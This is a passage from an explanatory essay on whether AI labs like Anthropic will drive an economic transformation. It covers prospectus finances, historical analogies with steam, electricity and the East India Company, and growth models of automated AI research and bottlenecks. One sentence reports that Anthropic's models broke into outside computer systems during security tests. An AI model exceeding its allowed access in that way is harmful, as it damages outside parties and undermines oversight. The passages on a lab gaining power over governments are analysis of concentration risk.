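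Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a better reason for worry. At the end of September they totalled $895.4bn, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic can cancel about $213.8bn of this, or owes it only if certain conditions are met. Zinner, using the final prospectus, puts the payments due within twelve months at $70.7bn. That is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in revenue over a year if it stopped growing, since four times its third-quarter revenue is $67.8bn.

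Anthropic could meet these commitments without a transformation, however. It expects to pay nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, which works out at a little over $100bn a year. A company with revenue of $200bn could manage that, and Alphabet's revenue passed $400bn in 2025. Anthropic is betting that it will become one of the world's largest technology companies within a few years. That is a bold bet, but it requires far less change than Hassabis's forecast of ten industrial revolutions.

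Anthropic's revenue is also fairly concentrated among a few customers. The five largest supplied about 25% of it, or some $8bn, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

OpenAI's finances are harder to compare. It told investors in March 2026 that it was taking in $2bn a month, when Anthropic was averaging about $1.6bn. By the third quarter Anthropic's monthly average had reached $5.7bn, though OpenAI will have grown too. PitchBook (2026) reports that OpenAI filed for a stock market listing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. Alphabet can spend much more than either. At the start of 2026 it planned to invest $175bn to $185bn that year, about twice as much as in 2025 and mostly in servers and data centres, and its profitable advertising business helps pay for them.

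### From 0.2% to 10% of American GDP

Anthropic's growth invites extrapolation. Its annualised revenue of $67.8bn is about 0.2% of US GDP, which is roughly $32tn. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Suppose it grows by 45% every quarter from now on while GDP stays fixed. The number of quarters, n, until revenue reaches 10% of GDP, or $3,200bn, satisfies

67.8 × 1.45ⁿ = 3,200

and n is 10.4. At that pace Anthropic would reach 10% of American GDP in the spring of 2029.

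The growth rate is already falling, so this isn't a forecast. Revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter, which means the rate dropped by two thirds in three months. If it kept dropping by two thirds every quarter, revenue would level off near $85bn a year, less than 0.3% of GDP. If revenue instead grew by a steady 10% a quarter, which would be fast for most companies, it would take ten years to reach 10% of GDP. The accounts cover too few quarters to rule out any of the three paths.

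Customers would also need a reason to spend $3.2tn, which is about a fifth of what all American employers pay their staff. They would be unlikely to spend that much unless Claude were doing a large part of the work that people do today, so revenue on that scale would be strong evidence of transformative AI.

Even then, Anthropic's contribution to GDP would be smaller than its revenue. GDP counts value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms to make them. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $60 of it to a cloud company, Anthropic has added $40. The $5.0bn of short-term computing power alone came to nearly 30% of third-quarter revenue. Some of the revenue comes from abroad, and some replaces money that customers used to spend on other software or contractors. But a customer who saves $1,000 of work with a $100 subscription gets a benefit that Anthropic's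 revenue doesn't include.

### Rivals, suppliers and shareholders

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast, as they would if the labs were ordinary suppliers. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had dropped more than 280-fold in about eighteen months. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, because customers who can wait a few months don't have to pay for the most advanced models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model.

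Many customers evidently won't wait for prices to fall, since Anthropic's revenue grew more than thirteenfold in a year. A lab seems able to charge a high price for its newest model but very little for last year's, so it has to keep producing new ones. That resembles the market for computer chips more than Google's long dominance of search.

Customers switch between labs. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a run of Claude models that people disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Investors have changed their minds just as quickly. In the autumn of 2025 they valued OpenAI at $500bn and Anthropic at $183bn. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth about $1.5tn, while OpenAI, according to EconoTimes'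 *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), had cut its target for a private valuation to $1.25tn. Anthropic overtook its larger rival in about a year and could presumably lose the lead as quickly.

Anthropic also depends heavily on companies that compete with it. Nearly half its revenue passes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, and Google owned 13.4%. Neither can vote those shares on general matters. However, Zinner describes supply contracts that give partners other rights, for example by setting conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and specifying what happens if it doesn't pay rent. He found no sign that a supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

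Anthropic buys chips and computing capacity from companies that also invest in it. Alongside its public offering, it raised about $26bn from seven chip and cloud companies at the same price per share, and five of the seven were already its suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and now owns about $1bn of the stock. Google bought $10bn of stock, which reduced the financing it had already promised by the same amount. If demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic, its lenders and its shareholders would suffer at the same time.

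Google is especially well placed because it gains even if Claude beats Gemini, both as a shareholder in Anthropic and as a supplier to it. At the offer price, its stake was worth about $200bn. Innovators have often kept only a small share of the value they created, and Anthropic's commitments to the owners of chips and data centres show one way that could happen again.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made it look even more like other technology firms. It sold shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports a first-day close of just over $97. The next day the price fell to $88.91. The company and a few existing shareholders took in $119.5bn, including the sale to suppliers.

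Investors could value Anthropic at $1.5tn without expecting a new economic era. At 25 times annual profit, a fairly normal ratio for a large technology company, Anthropic would have to earn $60bn a year to justify that value, or somewhat more because investors have to wait for those profits. Alphabet earned more than twice that in 2025. Buyers may see a small chance of something far larger, and some may doubt that shareholders would be allowed to keep the proceeds. The price alone doesn't show whether buyers hold these beliefs or simply expect Anthropic to be the next Google.

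### Two readings of the prospectus

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the prospectus as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much like "a normal company" as possible. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of aligning AI with human intentions as routine engineering. In his view, the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anyone selling shares has a motive to do this, because a pension fund that may like a careful company still won't want to invest in one that might decide to stop selling its product.

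The same document also supports the opposite reading, that Anthropic is not an ordinary software company. Anthropic writes of bringing about "an age of miracles" and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk factors fill about 94 pages and include a legal fight with the US Department of War and incidents in which Anthropic's own models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Mowshowitz himself identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

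Anthropic's business plan is stronger evidence of what the company expects than its warning about extinction or its sober tone. American companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over one they left out, so warning about extinction carries little risk for Anthropic and may protect it. The tone is also weak evidence, since lawyers discourage bold promises in documents that can later be used in court. But Anthropic has told investors that its commercial survival depends on automating AI research, and it has ordered computing power on a scale that fits the claim. It could still be wrong about what automation will achieve.

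## What happened to the firms behind earlier technologies

Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars because it expects customers to spend far more on AI within a few years, and a good part of that money to go to the companies that make AI models. The history of steam and electricity gives some reason to doubt both expectations. Each technology took decades to affect productivity, and the firms that introduced it kept only a small part of its eventual value.

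### The long wait for steam and electricity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam then added to British growth, counting both investment in engines and railways and the falling cost of the power and transport they supplied. He compared this with estimates of how much computers and communications equipment added to growth in the United States.

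| Technology and period | Added to yearly growth in output per worker, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Steam, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and communications, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computers and communications, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computers and communications, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam made its largest contribution 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Even then it added less each year than computers did in the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. (American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which accounts for a little under 0.2 points of the difference.)

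Early steam engines were expensive to run. In 1830, a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year, the same as in 1800, and steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power. By 1870 the cost had fallen to £8 because engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure engines, but nearly half of all steam power was still in mining and cotton. Crafts concludes that steam was never important enough to explain nineteenth-century growth by itself. The industrial revolution, the usual yardstick for transformative AI, therefore had no single technology or firm at its centre.

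Electricity spread faster, but it still took a generation. Thomas Edison began selling it in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines a year later. By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) calculated in *From Shafts to Wires* that their share had reached about 78% by 1929.

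The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show how suddenly the delay ended. American manufacturers had raised their output per unit of labour and capital by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then raised it by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few industries can't account for the increase.

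### Why factories had to be rebuilt

A steam-powered factory usually ran from one engine. Devine describes how the engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

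At first, factory owners just put electric motors where the steam engine had been. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but people worked as they had before. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.

The large gains came when every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Engineers could then place machines in the order materials moved through the factory, put everything on one floor, and use lighter walls, which no longer had to support the shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

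Few owners would scrap a factory that still made money in order to get these benefits, and David and Wright consider this the main reason for the delay. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper after about 1914, and at about the same time the end of mass immigration made labour scarce. By the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, so employers had good reason to make better use of their workers. The boom was therefore partly a result of immigration law, and even an engineer who fully understood electric motors in 1890 could not have predicted when it would happen.

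### Investment that the statistics miss

Rebuilding a business also distorts the figures economists use to judge whether a technology is working. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to retrain its staff, write software and redesign the way it works. National accounts include the cost of this work but mostly leave out the value of what the firm has built.

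Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning the business. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When the ten return to production, the firm makes 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the firm is only a fifth more productive than when it started. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first dips and then climbs, like a J.

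Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its equipment would cost to replace, some of the difference probably reflects what the firm has learned and how it has reorganised. After adjusting for research, software and computer hardware, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These figures are rough, because share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm.

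The J-curve explains how AI could be important even though productivity has not yet risen much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects so far. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that will never raise productivity, since its early years would look just as disappointing. Better evidence would come from firms that have already reorganised around AI. If they don't outperform similar firms that haven't, the later rise in productivity may never come.

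### How much of the benefit innovators keep

Even a successful technology may not enrich its makers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mainly through lower prices.

Nordhaus worked from profits and productivity in American business outside farming, and looked for profits above the normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the benefit. He judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year, as rivals copy the innovation and patents expire, while society goes on benefiting. In a simplified version of his calculation, where r is the yearly rate at which we discount future gains,

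share kept = 0.07 × r / (r + 0.20)

If r is about 9%, the share is 2.2%. This is an average over everything from new drugs to slightly better packaging, and individual innovators did far better or far worse.

Innovators could also grow very large on a small share of the gains. World output is roughly $120tn a year. If AI raised it by 10% and the labs kept 2.2% of the gain, together they would earn about $264bn a year, twice Alphabet's profit in 2025. If AI doubled world output, the same share would be $2.6tn a year, far more than any company has ever earned, so a single lab could become the richest company in history. However, revenue on that scale would be unusual even for a whole industry. By Crafts's figures, all of Britain's railway companies together took in about 6% of GDP between 1870 and 1910.

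AI could differ from the average innovation in both of Nordhaus's numbers. Labs may keep more than 7% of the benefit at first, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. But their advantage has so far shrunk much faster than 20% a year, since the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply within months of its release. Under the same formula, a lab that began with 30% of the benefit would end up with about 5% if it lost half of its advantage every year, and about 19% if it lost only 5% a year.

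How long a lead lasts therefore matters at least as much as how profitable it is at the start. A lab whose models sped up its own research might make new advances faster than rivals could copy them. It could also keep its models to itself and use them to design drugs or trade shares, instead of selling access and passing most of the benefit to customers.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* is more pessimistic about the labs. It points out that they have to spend their earnings on the next training run to stay ahead, and that rivals catch up when progress slows. The British company EMI had a similar problem. It invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel prize for it in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing.

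### Boulton & Watt and General Electric

Watt and the manufacturer Matthew Boulton became partners in 1775, when Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800. For a pumping engine, they typically charged a third of what the customer saved on coal compared with an older engine. By Nordhaus's standard, a third is a very large share. But when the patent expired, Britain's steam engines supplied only about 35,000 horsepower, less than 2% of the 1870 figure, so the partners earned royalties on very little of the steam power Britain came to use.

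Boulton and Watt also did not make the most important later improvements to the steam engine. Watt distrusted high-pressure steam, and other engineers, such as Arthur Woolf in Cornwall, developed the engines that eventually made steam power cheap. Boulton and Watt both died rich. Their firm kept making engines until the 1890s, as one engineering business among many.

Edison had a better chance of controlling his technology, because he sold a complete system of lamps, cables and power stations. But he had committed to direct current, which was costly to send over long distances, and the industry moved to alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse promoted. Even the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower came from Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee. In 1892 the banker J. P. Morgan helped merge Edison's company with a competitor, Thomson-Houston,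 to form General Electric. Thomson-Houston's managers took charge, and Edison turned to other projects.

For more than a century, General Electric sold equipment, competed with Westinghouse and answered to shareholders, while manufacturers, their workers and their customers got most of the benefit of electric power. Around 2000 it was for a time the most valuable company in the world, although by then it earned much of its profit from finance. It finished splitting into three companies in 2024. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a similar history, its investors would do very well, but it would still be an ordinary company.

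Large firms may do better than this at first. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that big companies controlling several stages of production captured the early gains from both the American railway boom and the internet boom. That pattern would favour Alphabet over a lab that has to rent its computers. But Daco was describing early gains, which Boulton & Watt also made, so the pattern doesn't show that Alphabet's advantage would last.

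### AT&T and the East India Company

Bell Labs is probably the closest historical parallel to DeepMind. It was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and could pay for long-term research from its secure profits. In 1947, Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor, which modern computing depends on. AT&T did not go on to dominate computing, which shows that inventing an essential component is not enough to put a company at the centre of a transformation.

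The US government kept AT&T, whose Bell Labs invented the transistor, from dominating the industries built on it. The Justice Department sued AT&T under competition law in 1949. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept its telephone monopoly but had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge and stay out of businesses unrelated to communications, so it couldn't sell computers commercially. It had already begun licensing the transistor to other firms in 1952, and companies such as Texas Instruments and later Intel built the semiconductor industry. In 1984 the government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly. AT&T was powerful throughout this period because of its telephone network, and the transistor added little to its power.

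The East India Company became a government, though it did not invent a transforming technology. English merchants founded it in 1600 with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. Its army won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India on behalf of its shareholders.

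A company can govern millions of people, as the East India Company did. It gained that power through soldiers, tax revenue and a royal charter, and no AI lab has any of these. A lab would need some other source of power over governments, perhaps a system that their armies or economies could not do without.

The British state was also slow to take back control. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, after the company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. By then, a famine had killed more than a million people in Bengal under company rule. The Crown did not take over the government of India until 1858, after a major rebellion and 93 years after the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

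### Whether AI breaks the pattern

One objection to all these comparisons is that no earlier technology could do research or replace human labour in general. People had to work out how to design better boilers for steam engines, which took most of a century, and how to plan new factories for electric motors. AI that could do such work would remove two of the causes of delay, and might spread far faster than steam or electricity did.

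Defenders of the comparison reply that it concerns adoption, which still depends on people and institutions. A mill owner in 1905 kept his old shafts because the mill still made money, and even a brilliant engineer working for free might not have persuaded him to replace them. Hospitals, courts and banks today have rules about who may make a decision and who is liable if it goes wrong, and a better model doesn't change those rules.

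This reply is strong where existing organisations have to change. It is weaker where new ones can replace them, since an AI-run firm would have no old factory to protect. It hardly applies inside the labs, which can use a new model on their own research without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. Economic history therefore gives us fairly good reason to expect AI to affect wages and GDP later than its makers predict, but very little evidence about how quickly AI can speed up AI research.

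The delays have also been getting shorter. Crafts puts them at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, about 25 years passed between the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 and the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially as historians could reasonably choose different starting dates. But the shorter delay for computers is a reason not to assume that AI will take 40 years because electricity did.

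### How the choice of case decides the answer

People who expect the labs to become ordinary suppliers can point to Boulton & Watt, those who expect governments to restrain the labs can point to AT&T, and those who fear the labs will rule us can point to the East India Company. People choose each of these firms because it resembles the labs in some way. Nobody has a neutral list of "firms like OpenAI" from which to count how often each outcome occurred, so we can't get a probability from four cases, or even forty. David himself stressed that the path from one technology to the next depends on particular circumstances, as the role of immigration law in the 1920s illustrates.

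Watt's career is enough to show that whoever builds a transforming technology doesn't necessarily control it, and the East India Company is enough to show that a trading firm doesn't necessarily remain one. The cases also suggest what to look for in the labs, since Watt lost his advantage when his patent expired, Edison when the industry chose another system, and AT&T when the government intervened.

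The labs seem less protected from imitators than Watt was. He had 31 years of patent protection, whereas DeepSeek released a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first. Whether a lab can stay ahead without such long protection depends largely on how much of its research it can hand over to AI.

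## What economic theory says about the size and speed of change

Steam, electricity and computers spread at very different speeds, and we can't tell from history alone which of them AI will follow. Economists try to learn more by modelling how a technology raises output and working out what fast growth would require. The three models cited most often in the argument about AI give results ranging from an effect too small to notice to growth rates that rise towards infinity. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI can do and how much the remaining work limits output.

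### The task model

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024 and first circulated his figures that year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and asks how much cheaper AI makes them. His calculation rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem:

gain in productivity ≈ s × c

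Here s is the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI affects, and c is the average cost saving on those tasks. Productivity means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. If bookkeeping is 1% of the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by 0.1%.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, so s is 4.6%. Early experiments with chatbots had shown average savings of 27% in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so c is about 14.4%. Multiplying s by c gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. By Crafts's figures, steam added nearly six times as much each year at its peak.

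The formula is sound for small changes, but the inputs are based on the chatbots of 2023. If AI instead affected 40% of the economy and cut costs there by 30%, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year. That is between what computers added to American growth in the early 1990s and in the late 1990s. Even with inputs that would have seemed wild in 2024, the task model predicts a boost similar to that of the computer boom, far short of the 7% a year implied by Hassabis's comparison with the industrial revolution.

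We can get a transformation from this model only by applying it to larger changes than it was built for. If costs fall by a fraction x across the whole economy, the same resources can produce 1/(1 − x) times as much. Output doubles when x reaches one half, for example if AI does 60% of all work at a sixth of the present cost. This assumes that the people AI replaces find equally productive work elsewhere.

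Acemoglu's approach omits two things that matter a great deal to AI enthusiasts. It counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out a drug that nobody could have discovered without AI. It also treats the improvement in AI as a one-off, although AI might speed up the research that produces the next improvement.

The labs hardly appear in the task model. Their prices affect c, because a customer who pays more for AI saves less, but the total gain doesn't depend on how many labs supply the models. The model's estimated gain of 0.66% is worth about $211bn a year in the American economy. Anthropic's revenue alone already runs at about a third of that, although part of it comes from abroad. Customers presumably expect to gain more than they pay, which suggests that Acemoglu's inputs were too low.

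### The research feedback loop

The second model is about AI research itself, and two opposing forces drive it. Better AI can do more research, but new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A version of an equation that economists have used since the 1990s captures both:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, for instance how much a lab can do with a given set of chips. R is research effort, and c is now a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given amount of effort produces.

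As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If the ratio λ/β is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, so growth speeds up. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth slows, even though AI is doing all the research.

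*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast progress could accelerate. (The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have a commercial interest in the subject.) It uses average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

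Carried a little further, the same arithmetic implies infinitely many more doublings in less than two more months, which is absurd. Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down there. Some problems have to be solved in order, chip speeds are limited, and λ/β must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens.

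### How well anyone knows λ/β

The values for λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with progress that slows down. At a ratio of 0.73, with β unchanged, nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months, and progress would slow to less than a fifth of its starting speed. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize".

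One of the averages, a λ of 1.40, looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. This is probably because labs were also buying far more computing power in those years, and λ includes some of its effect. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons the true ratio could be lower. They also give reasons it could be higher, such as that the estimates omit most improvements labs make after a model's initial training.

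Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a simpler way to estimate the ratio. When A has been growing at a steady rate, the two forces must have been in balance, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. That puts the ratio at 1, on the line between acceleration and fading. But the estimates of software progress they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only one stage of training. With research effort tripling, these would give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1.

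Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now, while AI does only part of the research. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, and the engineers probably overestimated. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold rise in productivity over the same period.

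This is good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period as a whole, but the 15% threshold assumes that λ/β is 1. If λ/β is above about 1.7, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range of central estimates, then 9% would already be enough. The comparison is also rough, because the two papers don't measure research effort in quite the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

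### How a small lead could grow

The feedback loop, unlike the task model, gives a reason why a lab might end up at the centre of a transformation. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leading lab, four months behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that long. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is 1.9 times as good as its rival's. After nine doublings at the central estimates, the same four-month lag makes it more than 20 times as good. If λ/β is 0.73, it is only about 1.1 times as good after nine doublings.

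So if research accelerates, a lab could become dominant even if its lead, measured in time, doesn't grow, but it would have to keep its discoveries secret and have about as many chips as its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power. But the equation includes only total research effort, not individual labs, so it can't be used to predict whether discoveries leak, whether staff take them to a competitor or whether a government intervenes.

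Faster progress in software might also have little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI can train endlessly on making programs faster because a computer can check the results quickly, but it is harder to check whether a business strategy was wise. AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics, coding and improving AI, while getting better only slowly at the messier work that makes up most jobs. The leading lab would then have extraordinary tools for a few purposes, but economic growth would stay close to normal.

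### Bottlenecks

If AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, a lab's research workforce would grow enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. AI uses around 500,000 tokens on research runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That would leave no chips to serve customers, but even a small part of this workforce would far outnumber the few thousand researchers employed by leading AI companies.

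These researchers would still need chips to run experiments. How much that holds them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If σ is 0, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight,

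1/Y = ½ × 1/X + ½ × 1/Z

where Y is output (here, the pace of research), X is the work of researchers and Z is computing power for experiments. We can set all three to 1 today. If X rises to 10 and Z stays at 1, then 1/Y is 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55, and Y is 1.8. If X becomes unlimited, the first term vanishes, 1/Y is 0.5 and Y is 2. An infinite supply of brilliant researchers would only double the pace of research.

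That result is very sensitive to σ. In the general version of the formula, unlimited X can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table gives the pace of research, with today's pace as 1, when computing power for experiments stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the researchers | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
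| 0.83 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83 and finds that progress could reach at most about 30 times its current pace. An economist would call that a severe bottleneck because it rules out an endless explosion, but at that pace a decade of progress would take four months. The argument that bottlenecks will stop rapid progress is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how tight they are, and the evidence on that is poor. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to estimate this elasticity, σ, for AI research as inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, which would be informative but expensive.

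Time can be a bottleneck too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't necessarily shorten that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks it particularly likely that each generation of AI needs some minimum amount of time. If so, growth would speed up for a while, then settle at a very fast but steady rate.

### What would loosen a bottleneck

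The formula for two inputs assumes that researchers can't do anything about the shortage. In practice they would look for ways round it, such as learning more from small experiments, or making each experiment cheaper. If Z is the work that still needs people, the people whom AI replaces elsewhere can move to it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that unlimited computing power could produce in that case:

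maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks automated, the maximum is 4L, twice the limit in the table, because each remaining task now gets twice as many people. The maximum rises to 100L when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000L at 99%. Automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first few, so a lab could automate most of its research with modest results and then see progress jump.

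The same paper argues that research needs AI to become both cheaper to run and more capable. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks still done by people eventually limit progress. If it only becomes more capable, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed workforce can't sustain exponential progress as ideas get harder to find.

A lab can also buy more of whatever is scarce. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can run within a single company without visibly affecting GDP, and Anthropic's accounts show it happening. A lab may need more chips even if its algorithms improve, because some software improvements help only large models and might bring little gain until the lab has built bigger data centres. Local opposition can slow construction, and it led to the cancellation of at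 least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the whole economy. Higher output pays for more research, and advances in one field help others. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, here meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result shows that explosive growth is consistent with standard economics, but it is weak evidence that such growth will happen, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is in dispute. Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature finds that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would robustly raise growth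 by a large amount, while automating research alone may not.

Bottlenecks also affect how much the labs can earn, because income flows to whatever is scarce. In the formula with σ at 0.5, suppose markets are competitive, X is the work that AI does in the economy, and Z is everything AI needs but can't supply. At first each earns half of all income. When AI becomes ten times as abundant, its share falls to 9%, and at a hundred times it falls to 1%. Similarly, Growiec and colleagues find that if AI remains a tool that people need to direct, its share of income tends to zero, and workers and the owners of physical capital get the rest. In their model of transformative AI, nearly all income goes to chips and robots. In both cases, selling abundant AI doesn't make a lab rich for long unless it has a monopoly or also owns the scarce input.

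### AI as normal technology

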